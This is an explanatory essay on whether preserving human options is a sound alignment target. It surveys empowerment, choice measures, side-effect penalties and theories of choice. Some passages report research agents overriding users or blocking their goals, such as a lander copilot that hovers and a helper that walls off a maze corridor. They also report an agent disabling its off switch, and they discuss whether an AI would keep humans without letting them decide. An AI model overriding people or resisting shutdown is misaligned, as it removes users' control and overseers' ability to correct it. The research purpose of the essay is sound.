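# Is preserving human optionality a sound target for beneficial AI?

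## What does it mean for an AI to preserve human options?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in people's interests. Most of its methods estimate what people want from their choices, ratings or instructions, then train a system to deliver it. In a smaller group of proposals, the AI tries to keep many outcomes within people's reach and lets them choose, without first estimating what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is an early proposal of this kind, in which an assistant increases a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing their goal.

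For example, a woman moving to a new city for work might ask an AI assistant to find her a flat. The assistant can search listings, book viewings, negotiate with landlords and, if she allows it, sign a lease on her behalf. She has told it her budget and not much else. It could guess what she would like and take the best match, or it could preserve her options by widening and protecting the range of homes open to her and letting her pick.

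A person's *options* are the outcomes she can bring about from her current position. A flat she could rent tomorrow is an option, but a flat whose landlord would turn her down is not, even if it tops her search results. All her options together form her *option set*, or menu. *Optionality* is how large, varied and reachable that set is, and a set can have one of these qualities without the others. Fifty identical studios in one tower make a large set with almost no variety. A flat that goes to whoever turns up first with a deposit is barely reachable for someone living 300 miles away. A *reversible decision* is one she can later undo with an acceptable loss. What counts as acceptable depends on her circumstances, so an exit fee of two months' rent makes a lease reversible for a tenant with savings but nearly irreversible for a tenant without.

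### The proxy argument

The case for such an assistant treats optionality as a *proxy*: something measurable that one pursues in place of the thing that matters, as a school might pursue exam marks in place of learning. What matters is whether the woman ends up better off. The argument from options to benefit runs like this:

1. An AI cannot reliably tell what people want.
2. Most goals are easier to reach from a larger option set.
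3. So an AI that enlarges or protects people's option sets will tend to benefit them.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) comes close to stating the argument in this form. Franzmeyer et al. observe that people's goals are hard to express in full and may be ambiguous or even contradictory. But agents with very different goals tend to need some of the same things, and the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of them. A helper that knows nothing else should therefore increase the number of states the other party can reach. They concede that success is "not guaranteed in the worst case", which is why line 3 includes "tend to".

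Much evidence supports Premise 1. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people act against their own stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of psychology and conclude that people partly construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the odds were the same. The flat-hunter may likewise seem to want one thing when she rates flats and another when she chooses between them.

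An assistant can also shape the wants it is trying to measure. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system rewarded for satisfying people's intentions will come to simplify those intentions, because simple wants are easier to satisfy. Their conceptual argument and toy simulations show that this could happen, but not how often it would. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target. They argue that preferences miss much of the content of human values, and that some values may have no common scale.

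*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 language models six-month chat histories from simulated users and tested whether they could pick which of five replies fitted the user's current preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers made the test hard by keeping only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history, and later models tend to master fixed tests like this one. The errors are more informative than the scores, because they tended to match the preference the user had outgrown. For two of the newest models, adding a single sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Having the old preference on record did little to help models infer how an event such as a new job had changed it.

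The same team followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Each participant named six preferences that a planned event might affect. After 17.5% of the events that took place, two to five of the six had shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events did not change preferences this much, so a guess from old data will often be fine. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests a different task, judging which answers suit a particular user, and there too the best frontier model stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Better models will shrink the part of premise 1 that rests on poor inference. It is harder to see how they would remove the part that rests on wants that do not exist yet or that are created by asking about them.

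*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that support Premise 2. It studies an agent that moves between the states of a simple world and collects a reward in each, and it defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If one branch of the world contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another branch, plus other options, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour the branch with more options as favour the other.

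If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two is worth 2/3, and the best of *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1). The woman can therefore expect the best of six flats to be worth about 0.86 and the best of 200 to be worth about 0.995. The extra 194 listings add only 0.14 in total.

Turner and colleagues had AI agents in mind, and their results became a standard reason to fear that such agents will seize power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't justify that fear. He distinguishes the claim that options would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that agents will pursue those options, and most of his criticism is aimed at inferring the second from the first. The proxy argument needs only the first claim, so that criticism doesn't affect it.

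Another of Thorstad's objections does weaken the argument. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of states in which an agent only does harmless things like counting sheep. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorems imply that most reward assignments favour going in and staying there. A sophisticated agent would notice that the states are all much alike, so the raw count would no longer mean much. Similarly, an assistant that maximises the number of flats on a list could pad it with copies of one studio. To remove the copies, it has to know which differences matter to the tenant, and under premise 1 that knowledge is unreliable. The argument therefore requires some knowledge of human wants. Coarse knowledge may be enough, for instance that tenants care about rent, light and the journey to work, without knowing how this tenant would trade one against another.

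The step to line 3 also needs an assumption about the chooser. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves one version of the conclusion, that an assistant that maximises a person's influence over future states also guarantees that person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable in the long run, that the assistant looks far ahead, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants a flat with no windows. The proof also ignores the possibility that choosing is tiring, or that a person enjoys a flat less because of the ones she turned down. The *n*/(*n* + 1) calculation has the same gap, because it assumes that she finds the best of the 200.

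### Maximising, protecting and breaking ties

Researchers put optionality to three different uses, which lean on the proxy argument to different degrees.

The most ambitious interpretation treats human optionality as a quantity to maximise. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many goals the person could attain, and how reliably, regardless of which goals the person actually has. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a choice of 200 flats gives 7.6 bits and a choice of six gives 2.6. Their working hypothesis is that an AI could be both safe and useful on this basis without forming any belief about what a given person wants. Other researchers maximise empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can influence which future state comes about.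 Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant along these lines. It writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make, much as a flat-hunting assistant might fill in the forms but leave the signature to the user. In an 18-person study, participants preferred the coding assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

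Optionality can also limit what an AI may destroy while it does some other job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent whose shortest route runs through a vase. Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions put states of the world out of reach gives it a reason to walk round the vase. An agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Under this design, the flat assistant would not give notice on the woman's present home before securing the next one, but it would sign a lease when she asked, even though signing rules out every other flat. Mitelut and colleagues propose a related term that penalises the loss of any goal, so that big gains on some goals cannot easily make up for losing others.

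Optionality plays a smaller role in Kanwal and Tran's scheme, close to a tie-breaker. Their AI mainly pursues its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, and shifts towards preserving the person's options as it becomes less confident in that estimate. For example, if the AI can't tell whether the person would prefer the quiet flat or the central one, and one landlord will hold an offer for a week, it keeps that offer open.

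Maximising optionality makes sense only if the proxy argument holds for every added option, so that even the 200th listing does some good. Treating optionality as a limit on what an AI may do requires only the weaker claim that destroying options usually harms people. Using it as a tie-breaker requires that options be worth something when the AI has nothing better to go on. Evidence that long menus hurt people would therefore be a strong objection to maximising options, but hardly an objection to a rule that protects existing ones.

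### Whose options?

So far we have considered only one woman's options. If her assistant books every Saturday viewing in the district, she has more options, but fewer are left for other people looking for flats. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated grid worlds where an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. Depending on the conditions, the assistant's help reduced the bystander's influence over events in 27% to 96% of the environments. The assistant's objective left the bystander out and included no instruction to harm it. Heitzig and Potham address this problem by combining everyone's power into one score, which rises when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one.

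Humanity as a whole also has options, such as repealing a law or switching off a technology, and these are not the sum of what individuals can do. If a city handed all its lettings to a single automated system, every tenant might see more flats than before. But as the human agents found other work and the old records went out of date, the city would lose the ability to go back. This would be a small case of lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes very hard or impossible to change. Preserving collective options can also reduce individual ones. A city that leaves land unbuilt so that later residents can decide its use offers fewer flats to the people looking now.

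### Three challenges from the flat search

Suppose the assistant finds 200 flats within budget. It can show the woman all of them, or only the six it rates highest. The long list scores higher on the measures above. The *choice overload* hypothesis is that adding options makes people choose less often or leaves them less satisfied. If it holds here, she may do better with six. But to pick those six, the assistant again has to guess what she wants.

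She then settles on a flat, and the landlord offers two leases at the same rent. One has a break clause that lets her end the tenancy early, and the other binds her for three years. The first lease gives her everything the second does plus a way out, so the proxy argument favours it. But being able to leave may keep her browsing listings, when being bound might have led her to accept the flat and settle in. If commitment works this way, the smaller option set makes her more content, which counts against a rule that protects reversibility as well as one that maximises the number of options.

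Finally, suppose she ends up in a home she cannot leave, because rents have doubled everywhere else. She is miserable for some months, but two years later she rates her life as highly as she did before the move. Psychologists call this *adaptation*, the return of reported wellbeing towards its earlier level after a lasting change. She may also have stopped wanting the garden she used to talk about, which would be an *adaptive preference*, one she formed by adjusting her wants to what was available. We cannot tell from her rating alone whether losing her options did her little lasting harm or harmed her in a way her answers no longer reflect.

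### What would count as evidence

Philosophers have three main accounts of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, and these accounts judge the trapped tenant differently. If welfare is pleasure, and she feels as good as she used to, she is no worse off now. If welfare is the fulfilment of desires, the answer depends on which desires count, because she has what she now wants but lacks what she wanted before she adjusted. If welfare consists of objective goods, such as health, friendship and freedom, she can be worse off for lacking one of them even if she doesn't mind. Mitelut and colleagues lean towards this last view. They connect their definition of agency to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which holds that wellbeing requires real opportunities as well as achievements.

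Most experiments on choice measure none of these directly. They record how satisfied people say they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, or whether people choose anything at all. A satisfaction rating is reasonable evidence about pleasure, weaker evidence about fulfilled desires, and poor evidence about objective goods. A finding that people are happier with fewer options therefore weakens the proxy argument more on some accounts of welfare than on others.

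Researchers often report an *effect size d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If tenants with binding leases average 7 out of 10 for happiness, tenants with break clauses average 6, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5. Groups that far apart still overlap a great deal. If scores are bell-shaped, a random member of the happier group outscores a random member of the other about 64% of the time. At a *d* of 0.2, the figure is 56%, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.

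A *meta-analysis* pools the effect sizes from many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. If long menus hurt people in half the studies and help them in the other half, the average is near zero and hides both effects. *Publication bias* may also skew the average, usually upward, because journals and researchers publish striking results more readily than null ones. A *preregistered replication* guards against some of this. Researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect any data, and then run an earlier experiment again. They can no longer try five analyses and report only the one that worked, and a null result is much harder to leave unpublished.

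## How have researchers turned human options into an AI objective?

To train an AI to preserve people's options, researchers need a number that rises when a person has more of them. The most common choice is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as something a robot could pursue when it had no other task. In 2017 Salge and Polani suggested that robots should keep human empowerment high, as part of a substitute for Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The formula is:

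empowerment(*s*) = max over *p* of [ *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*) ]

Here *s* is the person's current situation, *A* is the action she takes, *S′* is the state that follows, and *p* gives the probability that she picks each action. *H* is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely results. *H*(*S′*) is how unsure an observer would be about where she will end up, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is how unsure the observer would still be after seeing her action. Their difference is the *mutual information* between her action and the result. "Max over *p*" means that we use the *p* that makes this difference largest, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than what she usually does.

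Suppose she is in a hallway with four doors that lead to four different rooms. If she picks each door equally often, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she will enter and has none after seeing which door she took, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, she can choose among only three outcomes, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. She reaches that maximum by entering each room a third of the time, whereas using the four doors equally would give only 1.5 bits. If every door leads to one of the four rooms at random, her empowerment is zero because, although she can still end up in any room, her choice of door doesn't affect which one.

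Empowerment suits this purpose because, as the random doors show, it excludes outcomes she can't control. But it doesn't measure what the rooms are worth, so a broom cupboard adds as much as a kitchen. The designer must also decide how far ahead to look. If she goes through three hallways in a row, each with four doors, and every route ends in a different room, she can reach 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits of empowerment.

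### The first assistants built on empowerment

Du and colleagues illustrate their assistant with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to guess her goal may wrongly settle on B and open only that. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

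They tested the idea in a grid world, a simulated floor of squares. Four blocks that only the assistant could move trapped a simulated person in the centre. The assistant was not told which square she wanted to reach. One assistant treated every square as a possible goal and updated its guess as she moved. It got her to her goal in 50% of 100 trials, while the empowerment assistant succeeded in 100%. The guessing assistant failed when it pushed a block onto the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, and because she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about her goal and the trial timed out after 1,000 steps.

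With empowerment, the simulated person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.27 in the trials where the guessing assistant succeeded. When the guessing assistant had only two candidate goals to consider, it succeeded every time if one of them was right, taking 2.57 steps, and 55% of the time if neither was. So empowerment did better only where the guess was poor. A smarter guessing assistant would probably have moved the block again once the person stopped, so the 50% figure reflects a weak guessing assistant as well as a hard problem.

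Du and colleagues then ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so they approximated it roughly by having the copilot simulate ten random futures and measure how widely the lander's final positions were spread. Each person played 50 games with a copilot that earned a bonus for this spread and 50 with one that did not. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players said that the copilot with the bonus mostly steadied the craft. It took away some of their sideways control, but the slower descent made it easier to steer toward the flags.

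When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing at all, because a lander in mid-air can still reach much of the ground below, while one that has touched down has no further moves. Achieving most goals means giving up other options, so an assistant that only maximises options will resist most strongly when the person is about to achieve her goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family with a new child, which has far fewer places it can go on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. The flat-hunter's assistant would have the same reason to stall when she tried to sign a lease.

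The copilot that did well earned a reward for landing in the right place, although it could not see where that was, plus an option bonus with a weight of only 0.001. The study therefore supports adding a little optionality to an assistant that already has a sensible task, but not making optionality the whole task.

### Cheaper measures of choice

Empowerment requires a search over everything a person might do, and a simulator to work out the results. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just by watching, so they replaced empowerment with three simpler measures of the choice open to a "leader", the party being helped:

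- *Discrete choice* counts the states that the leader can reach within a set number of steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after that many steps, which also reflects how likely each state is.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, and needs no model of the future at all.

In a fully predictable world, entropic choice equals the mutual information in the empowerment formula, calculated from the leader's actual behavior instead of maximized over possible behaviors. In an unpredictable world, it also counts randomness the leader doesn't control, so the woman whose doors lead to random rooms has an entropic choice of 2 bits but an empowerment of zero. Immediate choice is close to zero for someone who knows exactly which door she wants and high for someone who can't make up her mind, so a helper could raise it by making the leader hesitate.

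Franzmeyer and colleagues support their approach with the theorem behind premise 2, that optimal policies tend to keep options open. They reason that a helper who opens up more options will suit most leaders. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will choose to shut down, even though most ways of shuffling those values among the states would send it elsewhere. The same difficulty applies here, because a leader also has one particular set of goals, and what suits most leaders may not suit that one. The theorem is a fair guide to helping a complete stranger, but a worse one the more the helper knows about the leader's goals.

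Their experiments had good results and one revealing failure. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice was almost as useful as one trained on the leader's actual score. In a game of tag, helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on its score. The researchers suspect this is because choice gives feedback at every moment, whereas the score changes only when someone catches the leader.

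The failure came in a small maze where the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Corridors offer few ways to turn, so the squares near the apple had low choice scores, and with a short planning horizon the helper blocked the entrance. A longer horizon fixed this, but the researchers could tell which settings worked because they knew where the apple was. Someone deploying a helper among strangers would not have that check. Du and colleagues' assistant, run in the same maze, blocked the corridor at two of the three horizons tested.

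### Measuring the influence people actually use

*Effective empowerment* drops the search for the best possible pattern of choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, added up over time:

effective empowerment = expected sum over *t* of γ*ᵗ* · *I*(*Aₜ*; *S⁺*)

*Aₜ* is her action at step *t*, *S⁺* is a state some random number of steps later, and *I* is mutual information. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. In the hallway, a woman who uses only two of the four doors, equally often, has one bit of effective empowerment instead of two, and an assistant gains nothing by improving the other two doors.

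The table compares the five measures for a single step. Except in the middle column, she uses the four doors equally often.

| Measure | Two doors share a room | She takes one door 97% of the time, the others 1% each | Every door leads to a random room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Discrete choice | 3 rooms | 4 rooms | 4 rooms |
| Entropic choice | 1.5 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
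| Immediate choice | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 1.5 bits | 0.24 bits | 0 bits |

The middle column shows the drawback of effective empowerment. A person with settled habits scores low even if every option is open to her, so the measure largely misses the value of options she keeps in reserve, such as a fire exit.

In exchange, the quantity is much easier to estimate. The method trains one model to predict future states from the current state and the person's latest action, and another to predict them without that action. The assistant's reward is the gap between the two predictions, which is large when her action made a difference. On a harder version of the grid world, with up to ten blocks, this assistant did well, while the one from Du and colleagues did worse than an assistant moving at random. The method also worked in Overcooked, a cooking game with a much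 more complex display. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored about 91 points, against 69 with a random assistant and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, it scored 72, against 59 with the random assistant. All these tests used simulated human players.

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models using a simple training rule. They took 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution, and cut each solution off at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the next word fragment, then of the next two together, and so on. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three fragments have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of about 0.86, but all three have only about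 0.43, so the assistant writes two and leaves the rest to the programmer.

The link to empowerment is that predictable text carries little information. A programmer who types a line anyone could guess hardly influences the future, so her time would be better spent on a line that is harder to predict. In practice, though, the rule trains the assistant to stop when its predictions are uncertain, without measuring how many programs she could still write. The solutions used for training came from another language model, not from people.

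In the study with 18 programmers, each person worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same underlying model without the training, limited to 20 word-fragments per suggestion. Besides the 78% who preferred the trained assistant, the study found that:

- programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the comparison;
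- it made about 208 suggestions per user, against about 333;
- programmers later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion, against 13.

Multiplying the first two results suggests that people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. They preferred the trained assistant even though they accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions, which fits the researchers' view that people value being left to make the real decisions. But its suggestions were about half as long, at 44 characters against 82, so some of the preference may be for an assistant that interrupts less. In tests with a simulated programmer, shortening the untrained model's suggestions to ten text fragments each made them about as acceptable as the trained model's in some cases, but led to fewer correct programs. The human study didn't test shortened suggestions. It also used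 short competition problems, where stopping a suggestion at the right moment may be easier than in a large piece of software.

### A proof that empowerment can miss every goal

None of these experiments settles whether an assistant that maximises empowerment keeps people able to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such an assistant can fail to do so. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot can arrange her surroundings in one of two ways.

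In the first arrangement, she has seven working switches, but the robot blocks her way to all four goals. On each of three turns she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but she can reach any one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or never reach one. That gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first arrangement. Adding more switches or more turns widens the gap without limit.

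The switchboard is a mathematical version of the padded list of identical studios. Real environments contain many such switches, because people have few goals compared with the number of details they could alter. In the paper's example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. The proof shows that the failure is possible but does not establish how often a real assistant would run into it.

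Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider the whole line of work from Du and colleagues onwards vulnerable to this problem. Effective empowerment seems to have a partial defence. If the woman ignores the useless switches, an observer can learn nothing about the board from her actual behaviour, and the board scores zero. The defence fails if she fiddles with the switches out of boredom. It also doesn't address a second problem in the same paper. If the robot rewires the controls so that each goal's button delivers a different goal, her actions still determine the outcome exactly, so the mutual information does not change. But she never gets what she wants as long as she keeps pressing the old buttons. A person would normally learn the new layout, so this problem is less worrying when the controls stay fixed than when they keep changing.

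They also checked how far the measures diverge in environments not designed to separate them, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no control was rewired. Empowerment was a decent guide in these environments. It ranked the states much as *goal revelation* did, a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. But the two measures picked the same best state only 57.8% of the time. This matters because an assistant that optimises hard will aim for the top-ranked state, where the measures agree least.

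They propose measuring attainable goals instead, using Heitzig and Potham's power metric. Heitzig and Potham also object that empowerment ignores people's limited rationality and the interests of everyone but the user. Yang and colleagues found harm to bystanders, as one would expect from an objective that ignores everyone but the user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not consider any of the measures they study, including the one based on attainable goals, a safe objective on its own.

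### Penalties for lost options

The penalty that sends an agent round a vase predates these assistants. In the relative reachability method of Krakovna and colleagues, it is the average loss of reachability across all states of the world:

penalty = average over all states *x* of max( *R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(now, *x*), 0 )

*R* measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. Ignoring travel time, if breaking a vase makes 40% of states unreachable and doesn't change how reachable the rest are, the penalty is at most 0.4. Because the penalty averages over states, it is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would be the same in both cases.

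Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline, the state of the world with which the agent compares the present. One possible baseline is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can have it. Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

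Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and follows both branches forward to catch delayed effects. The agent then leaves the sushi alone and doesn't undo its rescue of the vase. The sushi case matters for any scheme that protects human options, because people often use up options on purpose, and an AI that guards every option will get in their way.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never pursues. Before each action it works out how well it could achieve each extra goal afterwards, compared with doing nothing, and pays a penalty for every change:

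adjusted reward = task reward − λ · (total change in attainable values) / (total attainable value if it does nothing)

If the agent could score 10 on each of three extra goals by doing nothing, an action that changes these scores to 10, 4 and 13 has a total absolute change of 9. Dividing that by the do-nothing total of 30 gives 0.3. With λ at its default of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.2 from its task reward.

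The extra goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Random goals work because different goals require overlapping abilities. Breaking a machine, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

The penalty also covers gains, such as the rise from 10 to 13, because a penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to disable its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. Even with a penalty on both gains and losses, a simple version of the agent disabled its switch. It compared acting now with waiting one step, after which it could still have disabled the switch, so the measured difference was small. Comparing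 the action with a longer stretch of inaction makes the penalty substantial.

The weight λ matters as much here as the bonus weight did in the lander. Finishing the task ended the trial and left the agent unable to achieve any of its extra goals, so finishing incurred a penalty equal to λ. The task reward was 1, so with any λ above 1 the agent never reached the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using a statistical method that limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, so the method still requires some knowledge of what people want.

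Attainable utility preservation also protects the agent's own abilities, and people benefit only where their abilities overlap with the agent's. For example, a robot that can fly loses little when a staircase collapses, even if people need the stairs.

### Would an AI keep futures open for its own sake?

Some people on AI forums argue that nobody needs to build in a concern for human options, because an advanced AI would have its own reasons to keep many futures open. It can't predict what it will need or how its goals may change, so it should avoid closing off possibilities, and other minds are a source of ideas it could not produce alone. This reasoning would no longer favor keeping humans if they came to close off more futures than they opened, or if the AI could get new ideas more easily elsewhere. Thorstad cites a related point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans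 might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. But an AI could keep humans around as a source of ideas without letting them decide anything important. The argument is weakest for the off switch, because being able to shut an AI down is one of the most valuable options people have, and using it removes all of the AI's options.

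## Why would having more options benefit a person?

The simplest reason to expect options to help is that nobody has to use them. If the flat-hunter already has six flats to choose from and her assistant finds a seventh, she can take it if it beats the other six and ignore it if it doesn't. This is the principle of *free disposal*: someone who can throw away what she doesn't want, at no cost, can't lose by receiving more. If *u*(*x*) is how good outcome *x* is for her, a menu *A* is worth

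value(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of *u*(*x*)

and a new item can raise that maximum or leave it where it was, but never lower it.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- She chooses well, so she takes the new option only if it is better for her.
- Choosing costs her nothing in time, effort or distress.
- The old options are as good as they were before the new one arrived.
- Other people treat her as they did before.

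The assumption about the old options is easy to miss because it is built into the formula, where *u*(*x*) depends only on *x*, regardless of what other options are available.

Even if all four conditions hold, free disposal shows only that extra options do no harm. To show that they benefit a person, we also need the premise that people don't yet know what they will want or that freedom matters in itself.

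### Not knowing what you will want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a person finds a menu at least as good as any part of it, and he allowed her to prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He added one more condition: if a dish adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing to a longer version of that menu either. Someone who ranks menus in this way acts as if she had in mind a list of tastes she might turn out to have, and valued each menu by its best item, averaged over those tastes:

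value(*A*) = sum over tastes *s* of *p*(*s*) · [ max over *x* in *A* of *u*(*x*, *s*) ]

Suppose a diner books a restaurant for tomorrow and is equally likely to want fish or meat when she gets there. A dish she wants is worth 10 to her and a dish she doesn't want is worth 2. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 to her on average, and so is one that serves only meat. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, which is 4 more, because she can order whichever dish she turns out to want.

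The gain from another option shrinks as she becomes surer of what she will want. If the chance that she will want fish is 90%, the fish restaurant is worth 9.2 to her, and adding meat gains her only 0.8. The gain also depends on what else is available. A stew worth 7 to her in any mood would be the best choice if a restaurant served only one dish, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has fish and meat.

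The same arithmetic shows when someone else might as well choose for her. An assistant that orders for her and guesses her taste correctly with probability *q* gives her 2 + 8*q* on average. Letting her order gives her 10, minus the burden of choosing. If that burden is 1, the assistant does better by ordering for her if it guesses right more than 87.5% of the time. If choosing is no burden, the assistant can never do better than letting her order.

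Kreps's list of tastes is hard to infer from a person's choices. Only the product of *p* and *u* matters in the formula, so halving the probability of a taste and doubling the values attached to it leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not give by enriching the set of things people choose between. They also describe Kreps's later interpretation of his model, in which the list represents contingencies the person can't foresee. For example, a tenant may value a spare room without being able to say what she would use it for.

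Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, adds reasons that the restaurant example leaves out. People tend to underestimate how much their tastes will change, so they have more reason than they realise to keep future choices open. Choosing also helps people find out what they like. The diner wakes up knowing whether she wants fish, but people often have to try a job or a neighbourhood before they know whether it suits them, and others can learn from their experience. Schmidt compares choice to money, which is worth having before people know what they will spend it on.

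### Freedom as a good in itself

On Kreps's account, the meat dish is worth having only because the diner might want it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen holds that options can matter for other reasons too. His *capability approach* distinguishes a person's *functionings*, the things she actually does and is, such as being well nourished, from her *capabilities*, the functionings within her reach. Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither eats, and their bodies may be in the same state, but the person who is fasting could eat. A measure of wellbeing that recorded only their nutrition would miss this difference.

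Having a capability takes more than permission. Schmidt, who also treats options as abilities, counts something as an option only if no outside obstacle stands in the way and the person can make use of the opportunity. A fifth-floor flat with no lift is not an option for someone who can't climb stairs, even if the landlord would let it to her. People who adopt the capability approach still have to decide which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a fixed list, while Sen leaves the selection to public debate.

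If freedom matters in itself, one also needs a way to tell which of two menus offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions:

1. All one-item menus offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
2. A menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

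These conditions look modest, but together they imply that freedom is just the number of items on the menu. By condition 1, {fish} and {meat} tie. By condition 3, they still tie when soup is added to both. Repeating such swaps shows that all menus of the same length tie. By condition 2, {fish, meat} beats {fish}, and by condition 3, it still does when soup is added to both. Repeating that step shows that a longer menu always beats a shorter one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting rule "naive".

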